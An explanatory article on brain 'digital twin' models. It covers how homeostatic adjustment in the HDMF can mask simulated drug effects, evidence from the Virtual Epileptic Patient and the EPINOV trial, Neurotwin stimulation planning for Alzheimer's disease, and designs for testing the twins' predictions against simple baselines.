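A further difficulty is that the HDMF adjusts its own inhibition, which can cancel a simulated drug's effect. Suppose a region fires at its target of 3 Hz with an inhibitory strength (Jᵢ) of 1, and inhibition removes 0.04 nA from its input. If a simulated drug makes each inhibitory synapse 20% more effective, inhibition removes 0.048 nA and, with the DMF's constants, the firing rate drops to about 2.4 Hz. The general rule for self-adjustment then lowers Jᵢ to 0.83, which brings firing back to 3 Hz. Total inhibition returns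 to 0.04 nA because 1.2 × 0.83 is about 1.

If the drug acts only on the synapses that Jᵢ controls, a lower Jᵢ cancels its effect completely, and the model behaves exactly as before except that it adapts 20% faster. A researcher who compared only the settled activity would conclude that the drug does almost nothing. A drug that changes excitation has a larger lasting effect, because Jᴺ also affects the coupling between regions. Average firing returns to its target, but functional connectivity may not.

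Real brains also adapt to drugs, and people who take tranquillisers regularly often develop tolerance. But a dose of alprazolam calms people for hours, whereas a model that adapts within seconds would lose the drug's effect on firing almost at once. To simulate a single dose, researchers could hold each inhibitory weight, Jᵢ, at its fitted value. To simulate weeks of treatment, they could let the weights adjust and report the results before and after they settle.

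The result also depends on which property of the circuit adapts. *Excitatory-inhibitory homeostasis and bifurcation control in the Wilson-Cowan model of cortical dynamics* reports that, in a related model, changing the firing threshold of excitatory neurons can keep their average rate steady at any level of input. A brain that adapted to a tranquilliser in this way would keep the extra inhibition and become easier to excite, while the HDMF would remove the extra inhibition. Average firing would be the same in both, but the two circuits might respond differently to a second drug or to sudden withdrawal.

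### Cleaner air and better healthcare

The team also proposes using data from projects that improve air quality or access to healthcare. These data would be a better basis for a simulation than the associations found so far. If the twins of people in countries with cleaner air had 5% stronger inhibition, raising inhibition by 5% in a patient's twin would simulate the effect of cleaner air only if the air had caused the difference.

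Data from a real project could provide an estimate of the effect if researchers fitted twins to scans from before and after it, both in the affected town and in a similar town elsewhere:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

where A₁ and A₂ are the average parameter in the affected town before and after, and B₁ and B₂ are the same averages in the comparison town. If the parameter rises from 1.00 to 1.03 in the affected town and from 1.01 to 1.02 in the other, the estimated effect is 0.02. Subtracting the second change removes the effects of ageing and of anything else that happened in both places, such as an epidemic.

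The study would need around 1,700 people in each group, all scanned twice, to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations if the parameters are about as repeatable as those in the cuBNM test, which had an ICC of 0.45. It would also need several towns of each kind, so that a new scanner or a local factory closure in one town did not determine the result.

Pollution may damage the brain over decades, so a scan two years after the air improves could show no recovery even if the old pollution did harm. Better healthcare raises a different problem. It may lead more people to take medicine for high blood pressure, which could alter the BOLD signal through its effect on blood vessels alone.

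### Virtual surgery for epilepsy

Epilepsy surgery offers a clearer test of a brain model than dementia does, because surgeons remove a specific piece of tissue and follow-up shows whether the seizures stop. The Virtual Epileptic Patient is a model for people whose seizures continue despite medication. It divides the brain into 162 regions, takes the connectome from the patient's own diffusion scan, and gives each region equations that can switch between normal activity and a seizure. Researchers then fit the model to seizures recorded by electrodes inside the brain to estimate which regions start them.

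In *Virtual epileptic patient brain modeling*, Makhalova, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022) applied the model to the existing records of 53 patients. On average, 64% of the regions the model identified were also on the clinicians' list, but it identified only 44% of the regions on that list. The clinicians and the model used the same electrode recordings, so their agreement is not an independent check.

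The results of surgery are more informative. Among the 28 patients who had surgery, 77% of the model's regions matched the clinicians' list in those who became seizure-free and 63% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients who still had seizures also had more regions that only the model had identified and surgeons had left in place. The model may have found sources that the clinicians missed, or these patients may have had more widespread epilepsy, which would tend to produce both more such regions and worse surgical results even if the model's extra regions were wrong.

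In another retrospective evaluation of 53 patients, 25 of whom had surgery, the average false discovery rate was 2.8% in seizure-free patients and 40.7% in the rest. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy*, still classify the method as investigational. They also describe tests of a simpler idea, that surgery works better when it removes highly connected "hubs" in the patient's brain network. In an early study, surgeons had removed hubs in 9 of 14 seizure-free patients and in none of the 8 others. Network measures of this kind later failed to predict outcomes in a group of 94.

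The randomised trial EPINOV is testing whether the Virtual Epileptic Patient helps in epilepsy surgery. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software*, the trial has places for 356 patients aged 12 to 65, and the model's results are available for only one of its two groups. trials.co lists freedom from disabling seizures as the main outcome. The trial therefore tests whether the model improves decisions, which comparing its results with the clinicians' list cannot show.

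Around 40% of patients still have seizures after surgery, according to EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*. If all 356 patients had surgery and 60% of the comparison group became seizure-free, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to about 74%. If only half had surgery, as in the group that Makhalova and colleagues studied, the rate would have to rise to about 78% for the same chance of detection. EBRAINS expected the evaluation phase to end in late 2026, with analysis to follow. EBRAINS also describes a patient for whom the model suggested that a smaller operation could have stopped the seizures. Nobody can test this in the same patient, so the trial needs a comparison group.

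Other researchers have compared simulated brain stimulation with real stimulation. *Virtual stimulation of the interictal EEG network localizes the EZ* reports that, in models of 69 patients from five centres, regions that clinicians had identified as the source of seizures responded more strongly to simulated pulses than other regions did. The difference was clearest in patients whose surgery succeeded. The researchers also examined how 14 patients' brains responded to real electrical pulses. Nobody has yet made such a comparison for the twins.

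### Planning brain stimulation in Alzheimer's disease

The European project Neurotwin is closer to the twin study's subject. It aims to plan transcranial alternating current stimulation, which sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp. The current alternates 40 times a second to strengthen the brain's gamma rhythm, which depends on inhibitory neurons and is often weaker in Alzheimer's disease. *Digital twins for model-driven non-invasive electrical brain stimulation*, a project report on the European Union's research site CORDIS, explains that existing plans are usually based only on a calculation of the electric field in the brain. Neurotwin adds a whole-brain model because the field alone does not determine how neural circuits respond.

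Its coordinator, Giulio Ruffini, says the goal is to compare a patient's brain dynamics with a healthy model, then choose the stimulation that should move those dynamics closer to the model. This is very similar to the virtual experiment above. The project's pilot trial personalised the stimulation much less. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Digital Twins for Model-driven Non-invasive Electrical Brain Stimulation* describes how the researchers chose the electrode positions using head models from a group of patients with Alzheimer's disease. They then set each participant's currents with a linear formula based on three measurements around the head. This procedure adapts the electric field to the size of the head, but doesn't use a model fitted to the participant's brain activity.

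The trial was designed for 30 patients to have an hour of stimulation at home, five days a week for eight weeks. They would also have eight weeks of sham stimulation, in which the current stops after 30 seconds, with a two-month break between the two. It mainly aimed to test feasibility and safety. In CORDIS's *Digital twins of the brain to improve treatment outcomes*, Ruffini reports effects on gamma activity and a working procedure for planning and delivering treatment at home, but no improvement in memory or slowing of decline. The team now wants larger trials.

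To test whether the twin improves treatment, a trial would have to compare stimulation planned from each patient's model with stimulation that uses the same electrode positions and current for everyone. Even a clear benefit over sham stimulation would not show that the modelling helped, because the standard treatment might work just as well. EMJ's *Gamma Stimulation Improves Outcomes in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a separate Italian trial that made a sham comparison, randomising 50 people with early Alzheimer's disease to gamma stimulation at home or a sham treatment.

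Wang, Dang and Loui (2026), in *From Empirical to Simulated Brains*, propose using digital twins earlier in the disease, to find brain regions to stimulate in people with mild cognitive impairment. They suggest simulation because testing many regions in patients is difficult for practical and ethical reasons.

### The Digital Twin Brain

The March 2026 preprint *Digital Twin Brain simulation and manipulation of a functional brain network* has come closest to the kind of experiment that the twin team proposes, although it concerns mental illness rather than dementia. Its models combine each person's brain anatomy with their brain activity during a task. The researchers strengthened or weakened excitatory and inhibitory synapses in the models and measured activity in a network linked to symptoms across several psychiatric diagnoses. The same change raised the network's activity in some people's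 models and lowered it in others'. The researchers used these responses to group people and predict how their symptoms would change over time.

The researchers also compared the simulations with fMRI scans from a separate drug study. In both, the drug's effect depended on a person's starting point. This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, but the same pattern can appear without any drug. Because repeat measurements vary, people with unusually high or low values in one scan tend to be closer to the average in the next. Comparing the change under the drug with the change under placebo would separate a real response from this drift.

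*Digital Twin Brain*, a different project with a similar name, simulates changes to brain connections and calculates their effect on measures of thinking and emotion. Correlations with clinical scores link the model to patients' symptoms, while the simulated changes show how the model's inputs affect its outputs. Neither kind of evidence shows that changing the same connections in a patient would help.

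### Predicting how a person will change

The team regards predicting how a person later changes and how that person responds to an intervention as the two decisive tests for the twins. A fair test of later change could follow several hundred people with normal memory or mild cognitive impairment for two years. The researchers would fit each twin using only the first scan, choose the outcome and method of analysis in advance, and give their predictions to someone outside the team before the follow-up tests.

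The twins should compete against a simple formula:

change = b₀ + b₁(age) + b₂(diagnosis) + b₃(brain volume)

where "change" could be the difference in a memory score. A second formula would add the twin's parameters. Researchers would estimate both in some countries and compare their errors in others. Suppose the simple formula has an average squared error of 9.0 and the formula with the twin has 8.1. That is a 10% improvement, but the typical error only falls from 3.0 points to about 2.8. Such a gain might help researchers choose participants for a trial, but it would make little difference to what a doctor could tell a patient.

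A third formula should use the scan's functional connectivity without any brain model. If it predicts the outcome as well as the twin does, the twin may still help explain the prediction but has not improved it. If the outcome is a later scan rather than a memory score, the twins' predictions should also be more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, which is often hard to achieve over a short period.

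The researchers need a plan for participants who miss a second visit. Those who decline fastest are the most likely to miss it, so leaving them out could make a poor prediction look accurate. Medical records could at least show who developed dementia or died.

Epilepsy researchers have used a cheaper version of this design with existing data. *Individualized epidemic spreading models predict epilepsy surgery outcomes* describes a model that the researchers fitted in 15 patients. They then used it to predict surgery results in what they call a pseudo-prospective study. In the first 15 patients, a poor match between model and recording flagged everyone with a bad outcome, but 43% of the flagged patients did well. The twin team could do something similar with any cohort that already has follow-up data, as long as the people fitting the models cannot see the outcomes.

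### Predicting the response to an intervention

To predict how people respond to a drug, researchers could give each person the drug and a placebo in random order, on separate days, and scan them after each. They would fit each person's twin to the placebo scan and simulate the drug's effect before looking at the drug scan. They would use data from other people to estimate the relationship between dose and model parameter, and then keep it fixed.

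The simplest baseline for judging a twin's prediction is the person's placebo scan plus the average change that the drug caused in other people. A slightly better one would adjust that average for age, diagnosis and brain volume. If a twin cannot predict the drug scan better than these baselines, it has not captured how this person's response differs from anyone else's. Repeating both the placebo and drug sessions would show how much of the difference between people's responses is repeatable, and therefore predictable.

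A treatment lasting months needs a randomised trial with a clinical outcome. Before it begins, the researchers would use the twins to divide participants into those they expect to benefit more and those they expect to benefit less. The table gives two invented results, with improvement in points on a memory test:

| Result | Expected to benefit more: placebo | Expected to benefit more: drug | Expected to benefit less: placebo | Expected to benefit less: drug |
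|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

In both results, the people expected to benefit more improve by 6 points on the drug and the others improve by 3, so researchers would need a placebo comparison to tell the results apart. In result A, the drug adds 2 points more than a placebo in each group, which means the twins identified people who would have done better anyway. In result B, the drug adds 4 points in the group expected to benefit more and 1 point in the other, which means the twins predicted who responds to it.

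The analysis should test this difference in benefit directly and check whether age, diagnosis and brain volume predict it equally well. The test needs many participants, because detecting a difference in benefit between two equal halves of a trial takes about four times as many people as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

If the twins passed their tests, researchers could run a version of the EPINOV trial for dementia. Doctors would use the twins to help choose treatments in one group, and would base their choices on age, diagnosis, brain volume and ordinary clinical information in the other.
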